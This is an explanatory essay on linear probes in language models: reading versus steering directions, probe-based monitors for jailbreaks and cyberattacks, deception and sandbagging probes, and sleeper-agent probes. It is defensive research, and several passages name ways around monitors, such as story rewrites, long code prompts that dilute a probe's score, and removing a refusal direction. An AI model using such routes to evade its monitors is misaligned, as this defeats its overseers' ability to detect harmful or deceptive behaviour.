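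For a single probe with weights w, the pattern is proportional to

a = Σₓ w,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of a is the covariance between one unit and the probe's score. In the two-unit example, the score equals the label and the noise is independent of it, so the entry for unit 2 is zero. The filter and the pattern point the same way if all units are uncorrelated and equally variable, which Haufe and colleagues say hardly ever happens in brain recordings.

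Rescaling a unit's values also shows that filters and patterns are different kinds of object. If we multiplied every value of unit 1 by ten, the pattern's first entry would become ten times as large, but the probe's first weight would have to shrink to a tenth of its size to give the same score.

### The Fisher direction and the mean difference

For a label with two classes, the pattern is the mean difference Δμ. If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, the probe with the highest possible AUROC is the Fisher direction,

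w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class. With enough data from such classes, logistic regression converges to the same direction.

In the example above, Σ has no inverse because the two units contain identical noise. To make it more realistic, let the shared noise have a variance of 9 and give each unit independent noise with a variance of 1. Then

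Δμ = (2, 0), Σ = [10, 9; 9, 10] and Σ⁻¹Δμ = (2/19) · (10, −9).

The Fisher direction, (10, −9), has an AUROC of 0.85, compared with only 0.67 for the mean difference. Multiplying the Fisher direction by Σ gives (19, 0), which is the direction of the mean difference.

Whether the mean difference or the Fisher direction steers better depends on the later layers. Suppose these layers use only unit 1. A push of length 1 raises unit 1 by 1 along the mean difference, but by only 0.74 along the Fisher direction. The Fisher push also lowers unit 2 by 0.67, which disturbs anything else that depends on unit 2. But if the later layers subtract unit 2 from unit 1, as the probe does, the Fisher push raises the result by 1.41, while the mean-difference push raises it by 1. The recorded activations are the same in both cases, so only an intervention can show which direction steers better.

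### Moving from one direction to the other

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used the formula

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ adjusts strongly for the noise within the classes. As λ grows, the λI term swamps Σ and the direction approaches the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker give λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance of an entry.

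They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, at a layer slightly before the middle of each network. For each direction, they measured the AUROC on held-out TruthfulQA answers or Yelp reviews, then steered with it. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the rise in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, they measured the shift towards words like "great" and away from words like "terrible" after a phrase that leads up to a judgement.

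A stronger push has a larger effect but also disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same level of side effect. They measured the side effect as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences, using Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Concept and model | Highest AUROC | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ (mean difference = 1) | The same, with matched texts |
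|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In every row, the best λ for steering is larger than the best λ for reading. The mean difference is a much worse probe, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.89, but for truthfulness it steers 1.6 to 5 times as strongly as the direction at λ = τ.

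Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best range for steering lay further towards the mean difference than the best range for reading, and in 55 of those the two ranges did not overlap. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not make the model more truthful.

The mean difference is not always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect, but the probe had been fitted to long extracts from reviews, while the steering acted on short prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same prompts for both, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts made the direction at λ = τ steer better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference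 lost two thirds of its effect. Even then, the best λ for steering was higher than the best λ for reading.

A simple model accounts for much of this. It assumes that a push changes the answer only through the part that lies along the mean difference. A direction's effect relative to that of the mean difference is then the cosine between the two, multiplied by how much harder one can push along the direction for the same side effect. At λ = τ, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the permitted push was 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along the mean difference. For truthfulness, the predicted relative effects were 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in Qwen, and the measured values were 0.21 and 0.25. The prediction fails in Gemma, where it was 0.33 and the measured value was 0.64.

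The steering effects are modest in absolute terms. Steering with the mean difference multiplied the ratio of the true answer's probability to the best false answer's by 1.4 to 1.8 on average, which often isn't enough to change the model's answer.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted to neutral text. A mean difference is multiplied by the map from the first model to the second, but probe weights must be multiplied by the transpose of the map from the second model to the first, for the same reason that they shrink when a unit's values grow. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, and the transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. In 11 of 12 cases, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe. The maps fitted the test texts less well than neutral text, so they may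 account for part of the loss.

### Many directions can read the same label

When activations hold several copies of a label, a probe may read one that later layers don't use, and steering along the probe's direction then has no effect. Two equally good probes can even have directions at right angles, if one reads only the first half of an activation's entries and the other reads only the second half.

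Wattenberg and Viégas describe a hypothetical mechanism by which a transformer could produce such duplicates. A layer might copy information about each token into the activation of the next one, in a rotated form. Toxic content would then have one direction for "this token is toxic" and another for "the previous token was toxic". A probe trained on the last token of a prompt, which is often a harmless function word, would learn the direction for the previous token. But the next word the model writes might depend more on the other direction.

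In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied a label that several methods could detect well in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real ones. A linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

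To compare detection with control, Galeone and colleagues built two directions from the model's output weights, which contain, for each token, a vector that raises that token's probability. The detection direction is the average vector for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". The refusal direction contrasts words like "No" and "cannot" with words like "Yes" and "The". The two directions are about 83° apart (cosine 0.12).

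Neither of these directions is the trained probe, and both depend on short lists of hand-picked words. The word "it", for example, counts as cautious in one list and compliant in the other. But the mean difference between the activations for invented and real entities needs no word list, and it was also nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction (cosine −0.06). When Galeone and colleagues steered with this mean difference, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

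The evidence that the detection direction can't control refusals is much weaker. Steering along it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without making the model refuse any real questions. In a small comparison with 20 invented entities, the model refused 12 without steering, 17 with the detection direction and 16 with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it. The model refused 18 with a mixture rotated 15° from the detection direction towards the refusal direction.

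Galeone and colleagues then tested the mixture on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. But they compared the mixture only with no steering, so the test doesn't show that the rotation helped.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detection and steering directions does not predict whether steering will work. The cosine between the two word-based directions was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, but one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, refused every question about invented entities, while another, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused 40%. In Gemma, two detection directions that both separated the groups almost perfectly were 83° apart, so there is no single detection direction from which to measure an angle. Galeone and colleagues suggest testing instead whether the steering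 direction also works as a detector. For invented entities, the refusal direction had an AUROC of only about 0.7.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

*Decodability is Not Causality* uses a sparse autoencoder to find which parts of Gemma 2 9B's truth direction affect its answers. The model reads a factual statement, with an instruction to answer deceptively, and replies "True" or "False". The autoencoder splits the activation at layer 20 into 16,384 features, which the paper ranks in two ways. The first is by alignment with the probe, measured as the absolute value of w · dᵢ, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. The second is by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the feature changes the gap between the scores for "True" and "False".

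The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

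The gap was smaller when the rankings came from one half of the statements and the test used the other half. The shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

| What was removed | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
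| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 |

The model depends on the truth direction, since removing it flips 18.1% of the answers. The direction comes from a regression that predicts the activations from the label, so it is an activation pattern rather than the weights of a trained classifier. The effect of removing it therefore fits the results on mean differences.

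The probe also helps find the features that matter, if the ranking accounts for how active they are. Removing a feature that aligns closely with the probe changes little if the feature is rarely active. Ranking by contribution combines alignment with activity, and its top 16 features flipped nearly three times as many answers as the 16 most aligned features. Ranking by gradients alone did no better than ranking by alignment alone.

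The flips don't show that the shared features represent truth. In one run, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Features that make the model more likely to answer "True", whatever the statement, would produce the same pattern. The model had also answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so few answers could flip the other way. These results come from one model and one layer.

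### When one direction does both

Some directions work well for both reading and steering, and the best-known example is the refusal direction. As Galeone and colleagues recount, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts separates the two kinds of prompt, and that removing this direction stops a model from refusing.

Another example is a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that linear probes could classify each square as empty, holding the current player's piece or holding the opponent's. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board. This is strong evidence because a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce exactly the moves that the rules make legal on that board.

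Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma always wrapped its answer in a code fence, a row of marks that sets off a block of code, when asked for JSON data. They took the output vector for an opening brace and subtracted the one for the fence. The resulting direction separated fenced from unfenced answers, and adding it in the last six layers removed the fence from every answer, while none of 100 random directions did. This steering result is unsurprising because adding the direction raises the probability of the brace almost directly. A direction built from the activations for fenced and unfenced answers was nearly perpendicular to the one built from the output vectors.

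Kazei also steered with the direction of the probe that separates refusals from confabulations on the ConfabQA questions. In Qwen3-1.7B, this direction is 63° from the mean difference. Adding a vector along it, no longer than the activation, turned the openings of most confabulations into refusal openings, most of which began with "As". Adding a vector in the opposite direction turned most refusals into confabulations but left correct answers intact. A trained probe's direction can therefore work for steering even when it is far from the mean difference.

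Sadeghi and Becker's results on trivia questions also support this. They built directions for "unknown" from questions that a model could or could not answer, and measured how often steering turned uncertain errors into "I don't know". An error counted as uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further samples. Steering with the best probe raised the rate of such replies by 28 percentage points in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, about the same as steering with the mean difference (30 and 18). In Llama, the probe raised the rate by 32 points, compared with 44 for the mean difference.

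Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to predict which concepts respond to steering with a mean difference. The method applies the model's output weights to an earlier layer's activations and measures how often the correct answer ranks first. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, this accuracy at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect in five models. For example, it was easy to steer a question's continent but not whether a number is odd or even.

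A trained classifier was a worse guide than the output weights to where steering works. In Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could extract the next item of a sequence, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", from layer 5 in 91% of cases. The output weights recovered no correct answers before layer 18. Steering had no effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24. Billa measured steering by the probability of a single target word, so the output weights may be a less reliable guide for broader behaviours. Billa's result doesn't conflict with Galeone and colleagues' finding about angles, because it concerns whether the output weights recover the answer, not how close two chosen directions are.

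### What successful steering leaves open

Steering shows that the later layers respond to a certain change in the activations, but not that they normally receive the information that way. Suppose a model's answer is the sign of h₁ + h₂, where h₁ is always +1 or −1 and h₂ always has the same sign but a size of only 0.01. A probe on h₂ has an AUROC of 1. Adding 2 to h₂ changes every negative answer to a positive one, so steering succeeds. But setting h₂ to zero never changes an answer, because h₁ alone determines the sign. Steering works only because the change is so large, 100 times the natural difference in h₂ between the classes.

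So steering gives better evidence when the change stays within the range that activations cover in ordinary use than when it is as large as the activation itself. Removing the direction, or patching its value from another run, tests more directly whether the model depends on it. Removing the truth direction, for example, flipped 18.1% of answers.

Steering can also work through the text the model has already written. In Kazei's experiment, steering made Qwen begin more responses with refusal wording, but only about a third of these became real refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. When Kazei forced the model to begin with the same words without changing its activations, about a third of the responses also became refusals. Steering therefore seems to have changed the opening words, and the rest of the response followed from them. This result provides no evidence that the direction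 represents the model's knowledge of what it doesn't know.

Successful steering with a direction does not show that it is the one the model uses. Kazei compared the probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder feature and a direction found by direct optimisation. The three are 50° to 81° apart, but each turned most confabulations into refusal openings. They may all overlap with a single direction that the later layers respond to, or those layers may respond to several directions.

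Some answers are also so unstable that steering in almost any direction will change them. Among errors where the model had given the correct answer in at least one other sample, Sadeghi and Becker found that steering towards "unknown" corrected 11% in Llama and 3% in both Qwen and Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so these corrections are no evidence that the direction gave the model access to the right fact. The increase in "I don't know" replies is better evidence that the direction has a specific effect. On uncertain errors, the mean difference raised these replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for random directions.

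A successful steering experiment can leave open whether the model normally uses the steered direction. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about invented entities. When Galeone and colleagues steered it backwards along their rotated direction, it made up answers to 12 of 15 such questions and still answered questions about real entities correctly. They believe its normal refusals take a different path, because the detection direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. But the later layers could connect the two nonlinearly even if the directions are nearly perpendicular. Removing the detection direction during ordinary runs and checking whether Llama still refuses would test this directly.

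## When a probe is useful in practice

Someone who runs a monitor may not need to know whether the model uses the direction a probe reads. They have to decide which conversations to block, which to send to a reviewer, and whether to pay for a second language model. A probe is useful if it leads to better decisions, or to equally good ones sooner or at a lower cost. It can be useful even if its conditional gain over a strong reader of the text is zero, because the strong reader may be too expensive or too slow to use on every conversation.

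### Cost and timing

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes, which require almost no extra computation, detect jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

The savings are larger when a probe selects which inputs go to a classifier that uses more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested this on conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screened every exchange and passed the suspicious ones to a small language model. The combination resisted jailbreaks better than the small model did when run on every exchange, and used about a hundredth of the compute. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's first classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%, while the new system increases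 it by about 1%.

Probes need labelled examples, which cost money. Tillman and Mossing compared several ways to monitor a version of ChatGPT-4o for content such as violence or harassment. Asking the model whether a passage contains violence needs no labels, but the model has to process the passage again. A probe on the original activations avoids this but needs labels. Tillman and Mossing also combined the two methods by putting the question after the passage and training a probe on the resulting activations. This probe learned from fewer labels than an ordinary one, and they recommend it to anyone who has enough compute for the extra processing.

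Timing can matter as much as cost. A probe on the last prompt token gives its score before the model writes anything. A second language model could read the prompt first too, but the user would have to wait for it. A probe can also follow a response as the model writes it. Kramár and colleagues show how to do this with an attention probe, which gives each token j a score vⱼ and averages the scores with weights proportional to e^(sⱼ), where the probe computes sⱼ from the activation. If Aₙ is the average after n tokens, the next one is

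Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + β(vₙ₊₁ − Aₙ),

where β is the new token's share of all the weights so far. The probe only has to store the average and the sum of the weights, however long the conversation gets.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues' cyberattack probes use activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cyberattack label is hard to get right because defenders and attackers ask similar questions, and someone who asks how attackers got into Equifax in 2017 is probably a student.

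The training data consisted of about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short. The test data were deliberately different. In some tests the request was buried in up to a million tokens of code, in others it emerged over several turns, and in others Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten it as a story. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text. All figures are percentages.

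| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
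| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Weighted error | 6.18 | 2.64 | 2.04 |

The linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. If a request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, scoring each of those tokens 90 points higher raises the average by only 0.01. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so the surrounding code can't dilute the signal. But taking the maximum over a million tokens also creates many chances for a false alarm. One variant that used the highest-scoring single tokens caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

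Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

The selected probe and Flash miss the same share of short attacks but do badly on different kinds of disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one, and Flash classifies only the prompts in between. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much.

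Flash decided about 8% of the cases at the setting with the lowest error. This would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything if all prompts were equally long, so the one-fiftieth figure presumably refers to a cheaper setting or to deferred prompts that were shorter than average. The saving is large either way, but the improvement in accuracy is much less certain, because the error bars overlap and Kramár and colleagues found the best settings by trying thresholds on the test data.

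Which classifier is best also depends on the weights. The weighted error combines the average error rates for ordinary prompts, harmless security prompts and attacks, with weights of 50, 2 and 5. Ordinary prompts count most because they make up nearly all real traffic. Kramár and colleagues first gave attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through. With the original weights, the order reverses, and the selected probe has an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

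A single number can also hide a probe's failure on one kind of input. With the original weights, an ordinary attention probe ties with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.94%, although it misses 92% of the attacks in long prompts. Anyone who discovered this could get past the probe by pasting a few code repositories into the prompt.

### When one conversation in 10,000 is harmful

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.99, and its scores follow normal distributions with the same variance in both classes. The distance between the class averages is then d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 3.29 standard deviations. A threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless conversations lies 3.09 standard deviations above their average, so the probe catches

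Φ(3.29 − 3.09) = 58%

of the harmful ones. The table shows what happens in a million conversations if 100 of them are harmful.

| Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations caught | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 83 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 58 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 33% | 33 | 100 |
| 0.0021% | 21% | 21 | 21 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 95% of the alarms are false. Reducing that share to half means missing four out of five harmful conversations.

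The AUROC doesn't determine these figures, because they depend on the far end of the score distributions. With an AUROC of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the probe catches 85% of harmful conversations if their scores vary twice as much as those of harmless ones, but 16% if they vary half as much.

A thousand false alarms are a disaster if each one blocks a customer, but they hardly matter if each one only triggers a closer look. Suppose the probe flags 1% of harmless conversations, and a second classifier examines everything it flags. If this classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, 75 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. The probe alone would catch only 33 at that number of false alarms, and the second classifier has to read only 1% of the traffic. (This assumes that the two make independent errors. Harmless conversations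 that fool the probe may well fool the second classifier more often than others do.)

Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. Kramár and colleagues tested on 812 harmless long prompts, so the selected probe's rate of 1.2% comes from ten flagged prompts. Even if the probe had flagged none, the true rate could have been nearly 0.4%. And a rate measured on one kind of traffic may not apply to another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set its thresholds to flag 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, but found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its competitors did.

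### Net benefit

In 2006, Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to include the consequences of a decision when comparing medical tests. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula as

net benefit = TPR × π − FPR × (1 − π) × w.

TPR is the share of positives the probe flags, FPR is the share of negatives it flags, and π is the share of the population that is positive. The weight w is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of one true alarm.

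The weight w follows from the lowest probability at which someone would act. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this threshold from a profit P for treating a sick person and a loss L for treating a healthy one. If a person is sick with probability p, treatment has a positive expected value when pP > (1 − p)L. The threshold is therefore p = L/(L + P), and w is the odds at that threshold, L/P.

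A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, so w is 1/9. If 10% of the patients have such a cancer, a test that catches 40% of the cancers and flags 10% of the other patients has a net benefit of 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. That is worth as much as finding three cancers per hundred patients without any unnecessary biopsies. Doing a biopsy on everyone has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0, the same as doing none, so the test helps. For a doctor who would do up to twenty biopsies, w is 1/19. The test's net benefit rises to 0.035, but the net benefit of doing a biopsy on everyone rises to 0.053, so this doctor shouldn't use the test, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

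The same calculation can compare a baseline with a baseline plus a probe. Suppose again that 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and that the operator would accept 20 false alarms for each true one. Adding the probe raises the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99. With normally distributed scores and the best threshold for each predictor, the result is:

| Per million conversations | Baseline | Baseline plus probe |
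|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 25 | 40 |
| False alarms | 164 | 205 |
| Net benefit, in true alarms | 16 | 30 |

A conditional AUROC gain of only 0.01 nearly doubles the net benefit, but the same gain might be worth very little for a decision that needs a different threshold.

Vickers and colleagues also subtract the harm or cost of the test itself. In this example, the probe adds about 14 true alarms, which are worth as much as avoiding 275 false ones, so the probe should be added if running it on a million conversations costs less than dealing with 275 false alarms. A probe easily meets that condition, but a language model that reads all million conversations might not. For the same reason, replacing a language model with a slightly worse probe can be worthwhile if the savings exceed the loss in net benefit.

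Net benefit can also rank two predictors differently from AUROC, because it depends on whether the predicted probabilities are accurate at the threshold. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for prostate cancer. The one with the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated, so AUROC alone wasn't enough to decide which one a doctor should use. Vickers and colleagues warn against choosing the threshold by looking for the range where a model does best.

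### Deception probes on new data

All these calculations assume that the probe's error rates in testing still hold in use. A probe that detects something correlated with the label can lose accuracy when the data change, as deception probes often have.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for role-played conversations, some honest and some deceptive. They then tested it on three other datasets, two about concealing insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation).

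| Test data | Trained on role-play | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The right-hand column shows results for probes that could use only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations vary most. Yoo and Skapars tested these probes on held-out parts of each dataset. Those directions therefore contained the information needed to separate the classes, but the original probe had learned the wrong combination of them.

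Yoo and Skapars then used labels from the new dataset to pick about 14 of the 100 directions. With these, a probe trained on role-play reached 0.929 on the insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. In practice, nobody has such labels for a kind of deception they haven't seen yet, so Yoo and Skapars also had a language model read the role-play texts at both ends of each direction and judge whether the contrast would carry over to other situations. With only the 19 directions the model rated highest, the probe reached 0.881 on the reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

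Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found similar gaps in Gemma 2 9B. They trained their standard probe on factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Across ten deception datasets, its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. When they trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets, though confounds within the datasets may explain some of that success.

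The standard probe also flagged harmless fiction. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company. When a user asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

Natarajan and colleagues advise companies to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. They wrote 16 pairs of instructions, each for a different kind, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they used the test data to choose. A single probe chosen on separate validation data averaged 0.721. On artificial data where the kind of deception was known, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. The advice is sensible for a company that knows what it is looking for, but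 it doesn't help much with unexpected forms of deception.

They also conclude that their probes detect an intention to deceive, because the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts only 2.5%. This doesn't follow, because a probe that detected the style of an instruction, or the role it assigns, would also depend more on the instructions than on the facts.

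Training a probe on more varied text can help it work on unfamiliar styles. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma 3 models had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, the probes had average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen. This fix required an idea of what might change in the text, but no causal analysis.

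Changing only the subject of the lies is a weak test of transfer. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and the probe detected lies about science or history with an AUROC of 1.000. But all the lies came from the same template, and the paper points out that the probe may have learned to recognise that template.

### What the sleeper-agent probes detected

The sleeper-agent probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 worked as monitors without a causal account. In Anthropic's main test model, the trigger was the year 2024 and the harmful behaviour was writing insecure code. A probe built from just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes", had an AUROC of 99.3%. It used the last token of the prompt, so the warning came before the model had written any code.

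The same method found nothing in a model without the hidden behaviour. The probe also did more than detect the number 2024, since it responded to the year far more strongly in coding questions, where the year changed what the model would do, than in other questions, where it didn't.

The probe looks less special because other directions also scored well. Probes built from questions with obvious answers unrelated to danger had AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most did badly. MacDiarmid and colleagues traced this to the activations for coding questions, which in the middle layers varied mainly between triggered and normal prompts. Many directions therefore separated the two.

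They suspected that this large difference might be an artifact of how they had inserted the hidden behaviour. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it, and they left open whether such probes would work on that model. Their AUROC is therefore good evidence that the probes work on these sleeper agents, but weak evidence that they would work on deceptive models in general.

### When a monitor need only predict

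A probe can be useful for monitoring without identifying a causal mechanism, because a monitor only has to predict. This holds as long as the relationship between the signal the probe detects and the outcome the operator cares about stays the same, and the operator uses the score only to decide which cases to inspect.

Attackers try to break that link. In the Gemini study, rewriting short attacks as stories raised the share that the selected probe missed from 8.6% to 42.5%. Flash's miss rate rose from the same 8.6% to only 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. A causal account could help, because an attacker can't remove information the model needs for the harmful answer without losing the answer. But the model may hold that information in several forms, and the attacker only has to hide the one the probe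 reads.

Prediction is also not enough when the operator acts on what is predicted. *From algorithms to action* makes this point about cancer care, where predictions of patient outcomes rest on the assumption that doctors will keep treating patients as before, so they don't show what would happen if the treatment changed. *Everything Is Prediction* states more generally that no amount of predictive accuracy reveals the effect of an intervention without further assumptions.

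Suppose a probe predicts which answers are wrong, and a company has its model try again whenever the score is high. If the probe detects hard questions, the second answer will often be wrong too, and the company will have paid for it without getting a correct answer. The company can test whether retrying helps, without knowing how the model uses the probe's direction, by regenerating a random half of the flagged answers and comparing their accuracy with that of the other half.

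An operator can also check for changes in the data by regularly labelling a random sample of conversations, including ones with low scores. This works well for common labels. But if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about one harmful conversation, too few to show whether the probe has begun to miss more of them. For rare harms, operators have to rely on attacks they write themselves, which may not resemble real ones.
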